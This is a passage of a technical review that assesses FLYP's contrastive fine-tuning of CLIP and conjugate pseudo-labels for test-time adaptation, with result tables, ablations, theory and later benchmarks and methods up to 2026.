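For most experiments, Goyal and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller model than the one in WiSE-FT's main results. They chose learning rates, weight decay, stopping times and the mixing coefficient for weight ensembling by accuracy on ID validation data, and kept the OOD data for the final test. For full fine-tuning, they initialized the classification layer with the zero-shot caption vectors, so that method was not put at a disadvantage by a random layer.

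Each cell gives the ID score and then the OOD score. ImageNet's OOD score is the average accuracy on its five shifts, iWildCam's scores are macro F1, and FMoW's OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, ensembled | iWildCam | iWildCam, ensembled | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 58.7 | – | 8.7 / 11.0 | – | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
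| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 50.2 / 35.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

FMoW has no ensembled column because weight ensembling did not help any method there.

On ImageNet, FLYP with ensembling beat LP-FT with ensembling by 0.8 points ID and 1.4 OOD. Both leads are secure, because the 95% confidence intervals over five runs are only about ±0.1 points. FLYP's 2.5-point ID lead on iWildCam without ensembling is also well outside the margins of error. Its OOD leads on the two WILDS datasets are less certain. FLYP scored 35.6 ± 1.2 on iWildCam against 34.7 ± 0.4 for LP-FT, and 41.3 ± 0.8 on FMoW against 40.4 ± 1.0.

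### The headline averages

Goyal and colleagues' main result is that FLYP beats full fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points OOD on seven datasets. Five of these are ImageNet shifts, on which the average gain was 5.4 points, all measured with the same fine-tuned model. The gain was 2.1 points on FMoW and 0.6 on iWildCam. Weighting ImageNet, FMoW and iWildCam equally would give an average gain of 2.7 points. Ensembling helps full fine-tuning more than FLYP, so when both methods use it, the seven-dataset average gain falls to 2.0 points.

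According to the abstract, FLYP also outperforms LP-FT by more than one point, both ID and OOD. The ID lead averages 1.2 points over the three tasks without ensembling, but the OOD lead depends on ensembling. Without it, FLYP was 0.3 points behind LP-FT on the ImageNet shifts and 0.9 ahead on each WILDS dataset, so the average difference over the seven datasets was almost exactly zero. FLYP's average OOD lead with ensembling was 1.3 points. When another CLIP model of the same size, pretrained on the public LAION dataset, was used, FLYP had a small lead over LP-FT on the ImageNet shifts even without ensembling.

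Ensembling takes almost no extra compute, so anyone who cares about shifted data has good reason to use it. The ensembled comparison is therefore the relevant one for them, and FLYP performs best in it. But the results do not show that changing the loss alone makes a model more robust than LP-FT does.

### The iWildCam record

FLYP also set a record on the iWildCam leaderboard, with 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD. The previous best entry, from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), scored 57.6 and 43.3. Their method fine-tunes many models from the same starting point with different settings and averages their weights. The main version, the greedy soup, sorts the models by validation accuracy and adds them to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall. The result is a single network, but the leaderboard entry required training more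 than 70 models.

The two entries started from different CLIP models. Wortsman and colleagues used ViT-L/14 with 224 by 224 pixel images. Goyal and colleagues used a version that takes 336 by 336 pixel images, which have 2.25 times as many pixels. The December version of their paper acknowledges a "slightly different base architecture". Higher resolution could help with small or distant animals, so the lead of 2.3 points ID and 2.7 OOD can't all be credited to the loss. The ViT-B/16 results better show the loss's effect, since every method there used the same base model.

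The saving in compute is smaller than a comparison of one model with 70 suggests. Goyal and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method on every dataset except ImageNet, and kept the best one.

### Learning from a few labelled images

The ecologists may have only a few labelled photos of a rare species. Goyal and colleagues tested fine-tuning with few labelled images on two two-class tasks. In PatchCamelyon, the model judges whether an image of tissue shows a tumour. In Rendered SST2, it judges whether a sentence shown as an image has positive or negative sentiment. For each test, they drew 4, 16 or 32 images for training and as many for validation, and they averaged accuracy (in %) over 50 draws.

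| Method | PatchCamelyon, 4 | 16 | 32 | SST2, 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.1 | 71.6 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| LP-FT | 62.7 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| FLYP | 66.9 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 68.0 |

FLYP came first in all six columns. On SST2, its lead of 0.2 points with four images means little, but with 32 it was 4.4 points ahead of LP-FT. The lead there was similar with the larger ViT-L/14, 75.5% against 71.3%. These tests show that FLYP learns well from few labels, but they involve no distribution shift, so they don't measure its robustness. Goyal and colleagues also ran a few-shot test with shift, on ImageNet. With ensembling, FLYP's OOD accuracy was higher than LP-FT's by 1.5 points with 4 shots and 0.8 points with 16.

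With full training sets, FLYP had the best ID accuracy on five of six datasets, by margins of 0.2 to 2.5 points. On the sixth, a set of flower photos, LP-FT was 0.2 points ahead.

### Testing rival explanations

Goyal and colleagues hypothesize that FLYP works because its loss exactly matches the pretraining loss. But FLYP differs from full fine-tuning in several ways, any of which might explain the gains, so they tested these differences by changing one part at a time.

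FLYP trains the text encoder, while full fine-tuning does not. To test whether this explains FLYP's higher accuracy, the researchers trained both encoders with cross-entropy, using the caption vectors of all the classes as the classification layer. On iWildCam, this variant scored lower than FLYP by 2 points ID and 0.6 points OOD, and it was also clearly worse on ImageNet. Training the text encoder therefore can't explain all of FLYP's advantage, but it may explain a good part of it, since the variant seems to have kept about half of FLYP's 4.1-point ID lead over full fine-tuning on iWildCam.

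They then tried the reverse, keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder. This lowered the iWildCam scores by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD, leaving the ID score level with LP-FT's. The contrastive loss and the trained text encoder seem to work best together.

On ImageNet, FLYP did as well with a single caption template as with templates drawn at random from 80, so variety in the captions does not explain its improvement. Only the ensembled results dropped slightly, for all methods, because the zero-shot model was weaker with one template.

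Combining the two losses did not consistently improve on FLYP alone. Adding cross-entropy with equal weight lowered FLYP's iWildCam scores from 53.0 ID and 38.1 OOD to 50.4 and 37.6. Giving cross-entropy ten times the weight lowered them further to 48.0 and 35.4, close to those of full fine-tuning. On FMoW, the equal mixture raised the ID score from 68.6 to 69.0 but lowered the OOD score from 40.8 to 39.5.

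### What masking the collisions changes

Goyal and colleagues treat their test of class collisions as the most direct evidence for matching pretraining. Accuracy on PatchCamelyon fell by 1.3 points when they removed the colliding terms from the loss, even though removing them looks like an obvious correction. They conclude that matching pretraining exactly is important, even where the original loss seems wasteful.

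The formula for the image-to-text half suggests another explanation. A PatchCamelyon batch has 256 images, and if the classes are balanced, each caption occurs about 128 times. Without masking, the two classes have equal weight, and this half of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. If masking deletes the 127 duplicates of the correct caption but keeps all 128 copies of the wrong one, the loss becomes

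$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{e^{s_y} + 128\,e^{s_w}}$$

where $s_y$ is the similarity to the correct caption and $s_w$ the similarity to the wrong one. For an image whose correct caption leads by 2, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.13 and the masked loss is 2.91. Masking of this kind would create a large imbalance that wasn't there before, and the imbalance might be what lowered the accuracy. Keeping one copy of each caption would be a cleaner test.

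It is also debatable which version is closer to pretraining. FLYP without masking uses the same formula, but a pretraining batch rarely contains a second copy of an image's caption, while on PatchCamelyon half of the captions in the batch are copies. FLYP's batches were also far smaller than those in CLIP's pretraining. Halving FLYP's batch size left ID accuracy about the same but lowered OOD accuracy by 1 point on ImageNet and 0.5 points on FMoW.

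Unlike FLYP, the method in *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2024) uses a contrastive loss that doesn't push an image away from captions of its own class, and adds a cross-entropy term. Averaged over 11 datasets, it beat MaPLe, which tunes added prompts instead of the whole model, by 3.4 points with one labelled image per class and by 1.5 points with 16. Liu and colleagues also penalised departures from the original CLIP's predictions and used weight ensembling, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Still, the results show that a method can work well without matching the pretraining loss exactly.

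### Why matching is still a hypothesis

The ablations rule out several simple explanations, but none of them varies the pretraining loss. Every model in the paper is a CLIP model pretrained with a contrastive loss. The results would look the same if a contrastive loss were simply better for fine-tuning any model with an image encoder and a text encoder, however it was pretrained. One could test this by pretraining similar models with different losses and fine-tuning each of them with every loss. If matching the pretraining loss is what helps, the best fine-tuning loss should change with the pretraining loss. Goyal and colleagues call the explanation of their result "an open challenge".

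They link the result to their July paper in a single remark, saying that reusing a model's training loss had helped in other settings too. The July paper has stronger evidence than the December one for a link between the training loss and the best loss for adapting a model, in that its experiments varied the training loss. When it changed from cross-entropy to squared loss or PolyLoss, the adaptation loss that worked best usually changed with it, as the theory predicted.

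But the July derivation doesn't carry over to FLYP. It assumes a model that has nearly minimised its training loss, and uses this to reconstruct missing labels from the logits. In fine-tuning, the labels are already available, and cross-entropy is as easy to compute as the contrastive loss. The derivation doesn't explain why one loss should lead to better accuracy than the other on photos from a new camera.

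## After publication: theory, benchmarks and stronger methods, 2022 to 2026

Goyal and colleagues supported conjugate pseudo-labels with an informal derivation and experiments, but did not prove that training on these labels improves a classifier. Later in 2022, Wang and Wibisono proved this for a simple case.

### A proof for two clouds of points

In their model, the new data form two clouds of points, one centred at $\mu$ with label $+1$ and the other at $-\mu$ with label $-1$. Both have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ and uses its sign as the predicted label. Its error depends only on the angle between $w$ and $\mu$ and is lowest when the angle is zero. The classifier starts at an angle below 90°, so it already does better than chance on the new data.

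Let $a$ be the component of $w$ along $\mu$, and $b$ the length of the rest. Without noise ($\sigma = 0$), every data point lies at $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and adaptation never changes $b$. The classifier therefore turns towards $\mu$ only if $a$ grows. For squared loss and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\text{hard label:}\quad a_{t+1} = (1-\eta\|\mu\|^2)\,a_t + \eta\|\mu\|$$

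$$\text{conjugate label:}\quad a_{t+1} = (1+\eta\|\mu\|^2)\,a_t$$

A hard label pulls the score towards 1 or $-1$. With a small enough learning rate, $a$ settles at $1/\|\mu\|$, and the classifier stops turning. The conjugate label is the score itself, so each step multiplies $a$ by the same factor and the angle shrinks exponentially. For example, if $\|\mu\| = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = b = 0.5$, the angle starts at 45°. Hard labels only reduce it to 27°, while conjugate labels reduce it to about 8° after 20 steps and half a degree after 50.

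Here, the unlimited growth of the logits turns the classifier in the right direction, though it had looked like a weakness of the conjugate loss for squared loss.

Wang and Wibisono note that a classifier can be perfect without pointing along $\mu$. Without noise, any angle below 90° puts every point in the right class, so the classifier made no errors even before it adapted, and finding the direction that hard labels miss would not have improved its accuracy. With noise, the direction affects accuracy. If $\sigma$ is half of $\|\mu\|$, the error is 3.7% at 27° and 2.3% at 0°. Their proof for conjugate labels covers both cases, with the ratio $a/b$ growing by a factor of $1 + \eta\|\mu\|^2/(1+\eta\sigma^2)$ at each step, but they proved that hard labels fail only for the noiseless case.

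In theory, the two labels differ less under other losses. Under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, and under exponential loss, both labels lead to the right direction. The guaranteed growth of $a/b$ is of the same order for both, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. These proofs assume no noise, and for conjugate labels they also require a minimum score at the start. Conjugate labels did better in simulations, and Wang and Wibisono suggest this is because the gradient of the conjugate loss fades more slowly as the score grows. Conjugate labels therefore have a proven advantage only under squared loss, where the evidence from real images had been weakest. All the results concern linear classifiers with two classes, and the convergence proofs assume unlimited unlabelled data.

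### Results with the best possible settings

The proofs don't show how to choose a learning rate or a temperature, which Goyal and colleagues had chosen using labelled images. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined how much such choices matter in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. They report results on their benchmark, TTAB, for ten methods, including conjugate pseudo-labels, and describe three pitfalls.

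The first pitfall is that results depend on tuning. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, TENT with a learning rate of 0.005 reached 73.3% accuracy with one step per batch and 33.7% with five. Each update also affects all later batches. When Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best version of the model after every batch, accuracy rose for the first few batches and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model that best fit one batch was a poor starting point for the next.

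The result also depends on the starting model. Training with strong image alterations, such as AugMix, made models more robust to corruption, but adaptation then added little. Fully trained models that used these alterations still had the best accuracy after adaptation, so the small gain is no reason to avoid the alterations.

The third is that no method coped with every kind of shift, even when the settings were chosen using the true test labels. The table gives errors in % for methods that keep adapting from batch to batch. For Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the figure is the error in the worst group.

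| Test data | No adaptation | TENT | Conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 39.5 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| Waterbirds | 29.1 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | 7.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, similar images in sequence | 44.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

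Conjugate pseudo-labels and TENT have nearly the same profile, as expected if the models were trained with cross-entropy. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about models trained with PolyLoss, for which the two methods differ.

The last two rows matter most for a deployed system. A camera trap may photograph one herd for an hour, so that a whole batch shows the same species. Batch normalisation statistics recomputed from such a batch don't represent the data as a whole. Recomputing the statistics, with no adaptation loss, produced 77.8% error on the uneven classes, which a better pseudo-label can't fix. When group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, replaced batch normalisation, the conjugate method still did worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C. Its average error with continuous adaptation was 39.0%, against 30.9% for the unadapted network.

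### Choosing settings without labels

TTAB shows how well the methods can perform when the experimenter knows the correct labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) examined how much of that performance remains without those labels, testing seven methods on five datasets. They did not test conjugate pseudo-labels, but they included the closely related TENT.

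They compared several rules for picking the settings, including the lowest entropy on the test data, the accuracy on the original data after adaptation, and the accuracy on a different shifted dataset. They also tried labelling 100 randomly chosen test images. The table gives TENT's accuracy in percent.

| How the settings were chosen | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 18.0 |
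| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy on original data | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Accuracy on another shifted dataset | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| 100 labelled test images | 59.2 | 30.3 |
| All test labels | 60.2 | 31.4 |

TENT minimises entropy, but entropy is a very poor guide for choosing TENT's settings. A model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has an entropy of zero, so the adaptation loss can guide small updates but can't be used to detect when they have gone too far.

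The other rules for choosing settings did well in this table but were not dependable. With EATA, a variant of TENT that skips unreliable images, settings chosen on another dataset gave 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 36.0% for the best settings. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times, TENT's accuracy fell to 28.7% with settings from another dataset, compared with 60.4% with the best settings. In the standard tests, choosing settings with a hundred labels usually came within a percentage point of the best result. The ecologists with a new camera may gain more from an afternoon of labelling than from a better adaptation loss.

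### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A partial answer also came from Kolter's own group. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on an earlier observation about large collections of models. On many shifts, if one plots each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, on a suitably stretched scale, the points fall on a line:

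$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + c$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The agreement between two models, meaning the share of images on which they predict the same class, tends to follow a line with almost the same slope $s$ and intercept $c$. Because measuring agreement requires no labels, one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its known ID accuracy.

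Some shifts break the pattern. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, models with ID accuracies of 92% to 95% had OOD accuracies from 10% to 50%. Kim and colleagues found that adaptation restored the line. After TENT, the average error of the estimate fell to 2.34 percentage points. The error before TENT was 11.99 points according to the paper's introduction and 10.76 according to its results section. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the error was 1.0 points for models adapted with conjugate pseudo-labels and 5.9 for unadapted models.

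Their explanation starts from a theorem about linear classifiers. If a shift only multiplies the class means by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, accuracy follows an exact line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Real corruptions also change the directions of the means and the shape of the spread, but after adaptation the directions matched well in the network's last layer of features. The cosine similarity between the class means of clean and noisy images rose from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics was enough for this, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular pseudo-label.

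Settings can therefore also be tuned by adapting with each candidate and keeping the one with the best ID accuracy. For conjugate pseudo-labels, this rule came within an average of 0.2 points of the best OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100-C. But when used to choose TENT's learning rate on ImageNet-C, it fell 9.7 points short of the best accuracy. Cygert and colleagues tested nearly the same rule and also found that it avoids collapsed models but often misses the best one.

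Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps, architecture and length of the original training. They did not vary the temperature, which had mattered considerably in the 2022 experiments. The method also requires labelled ID data, which fully test-time adaptation was meant to avoid. A small amount may suffice, since 5% of the ID data gave nearly the same estimates. The benefit was slight on iWildCam, where the error of one version of the estimate fell from 3.5 points to 2.6 after TENT and that of another stayed at about 3.

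### Is the loss optimal?

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the conjugate result more strongly than the evidence supports. They write that Goyal's team showed theoretically that using a model's own predictions "recovers the optimal TTA loss" for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues derived an approximation but left open which adaptation loss is best. Wang and Wibisono proved that adaptation converges in their model, but they did not prove that the conjugate loss is better than every other loss. In the TTAB benchmark, SHOT, which updates the whole feature extractor, had lower error than the conjugate method on both corrupted CIFAR datasets. For cross-entropy, it would be fairer to describe the conjugate loss as a principled loss that works about as well as its rivals.

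### FLYP on each ImageNet shift

FLYP, by contrast, has served as a baseline for newer methods of fine-tuning CLIP. In *TRACER*, an ICML paper, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained FLYP and several other methods and reported accuracy on each shift separately. The figures are percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet | Average of the five shifts |
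|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| LP-FT | 82.4 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 54.8 | 59.5 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 64.1 |

FLYP's average is about a point higher than zero-shot CLIP's, but nearly all of the gain comes from ImageNetV2, the set most like the training data. FLYP scores more than six points lower than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and one and a half points lower on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss therefore still damaged some of CLIP's existing abilities.

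FLYP was also half a point behind LP-FT on average, which is close to what Goyal and colleagues had found without weight ensembling. The order isn't firm, because FLYP leads by 60.6% to 59.4% in a second table in the same paper, which leaves out ObjectNet and uses different results for LP-FT.

FLYP led LP-FT by a wide margin with the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The next table gives average OOD accuracy in %, followed by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.184 means a gap of about 18 percentage points.

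| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | 41.6 / 0.327 | 59.9 / 0.147 | 64.1 / 0.252 |
| FLYP | 42.7 / 0.213 | 59.5 / 0.184 | 71.4 / 0.147 |
| CaRot | 42.7 / 0.211 | 62.5 / 0.079 | 74.1 / 0.074 |
| TRACER | 42.7 / 0.181 | 64.1 / 0.073 | 75.3 / 0.073 |

Sending doubtful photos to a human expert works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. FLYP was better calibrated than LP-FT on two of the three models, but on both vision transformers its calibration error was about twice that of the newer methods. Oh and colleagues designed CaRot, published in 2024, to improve OOD accuracy and calibration together. On the ResNet-50, neither CaRot nor TRACER was noticeably more accurate than FLYP.

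### Keeping the loss and adding a teacher

CaRot and TRACER both keep a contrastive loss and add self-distillation. The model being trained, called the student, is paired with a teacher, a copy whose weights are an average of the student's earlier weights. An extra loss term penalises the student when its outputs differ from the teacher's, which limits how far it moves from what it could do before.

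CaRot and TRACER average the model's weights differently. CaRot's teacher is an exponential moving average, in which old weights count for less and less. As training converges, the teacher becomes almost identical to the student, and the penalty fades. TRACER's teacher averages over the whole course of training and gives most weight to the beginning and the end. By the last step, the first tenth of training carries about 20% of the total weight, so the teacher keeps a good part of the pretrained model. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between teacher and student shrank steadily during training with an exponential average but stayed larger with theirs. An epoch took about 22 minutes with TRACER, 29 with CaRot and 16 with direct fine-tuning.

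TRACER's lead of 4.6 points over FLYP overstates its practical advantage. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues don't mention using weight ensembling for FLYP, which reached 63.2% with it in the original experiments. That is higher than their result for CaRot and less than a point below their result for TRACER, though the figures come from different training runs and ensembling might also help the newer methods. The table with four shifts has a more direct mismatch, because it compares FLYP, at 60.6%, with Model Stock, at 62.4%, which averages pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

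### What contrastive fine-tuning overwrites

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also offer a theory of the damage. They treat the image encoder as a matrix $W$, freeze the text encoder and replace the contrastive loss with a linear approximation. Fine-tuning then becomes a least-squares problem:

$$\min_W \tfrac12\,\|WX - Y\|^2$$

The columns of $X$ are the $n$ training images. If $t_i$ is the vector of image $i$'s caption, the corresponding column of $Y$ is $n t_i - \sum_j t_j$, which points towards the image's own caption and away from the others. Starting from the pretrained matrix $W_0$, gradient descent arrives at

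$$W = W_0(I - P) + W^\star$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions that the training images span, and $W^\star$ is the smallest solution of the least-squares problem. In directions that the training images don't cover, the pretrained encoder survives intact. In those they do cover, the new solution replaces it completely.

Kumar and colleagues had found the same division when they analyzed full fine-tuning, but they attributed the harm to a classification layer that no longer suited the features that had not changed. Here the caption vectors stay fixed, and the harm is the loss of pretrained knowledge in the directions that training covers.

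Self-distillation from a fixed copy of the pretrained model changes the result. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the encoder in the covered directions becomes a mixture,

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0P + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W^\star$$

so $\lambda = 1$ gives equal parts of old and new. The drawback is that the model never quite reaches the best solution for the new task. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that with TRACER's moving teacher it does.

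That proof doesn't fully explain TRACER's robustness. If the student reaches $W^\star$ in the covered directions and keeps $W_0$ elsewhere, it ends exactly where direct fine-tuning ends. Within the linear theory, any advantage in robustness must therefore come from stopping before that point, and the argument for TRACER does rely on the teacher's pull during a limited number of steps. The theory also simplifies by freezing the text encoder. TRACER trains both encoders, and freezing the text encoder had lowered FLYP's scores on iWildCam.

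A small experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues supports the broader point about forgetting. They pretrained a model on handwritten digits with captions, then fine-tuned its image encoder on digits whose colour nearly always indicated whether they were below five. Direct fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.8% with a fixed teacher and by 0.1% with a moving one. Direct fine-tuning followed the theory's contrastive set-up, so using the same kind of loss as in pretraining did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

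Other work from 2026 also leaves the role of the loss unsettled. SAE-FT, another method for fine-tuning CLIP, returns to cross-entropy. AdvFLYP addresses adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a model fail. FLYP with captions made from class labels didn't improve robustness to these images, but contrastive training on adversarial web images with their real captions did. Such pairs resemble CLIP's pretraining data much more closely than images captioned "a photo of a zebra" do. Matching the pretraining data may therefore matter as well as matching the loss, but the comparison changes both the images and the captions, so it can't show which helped.
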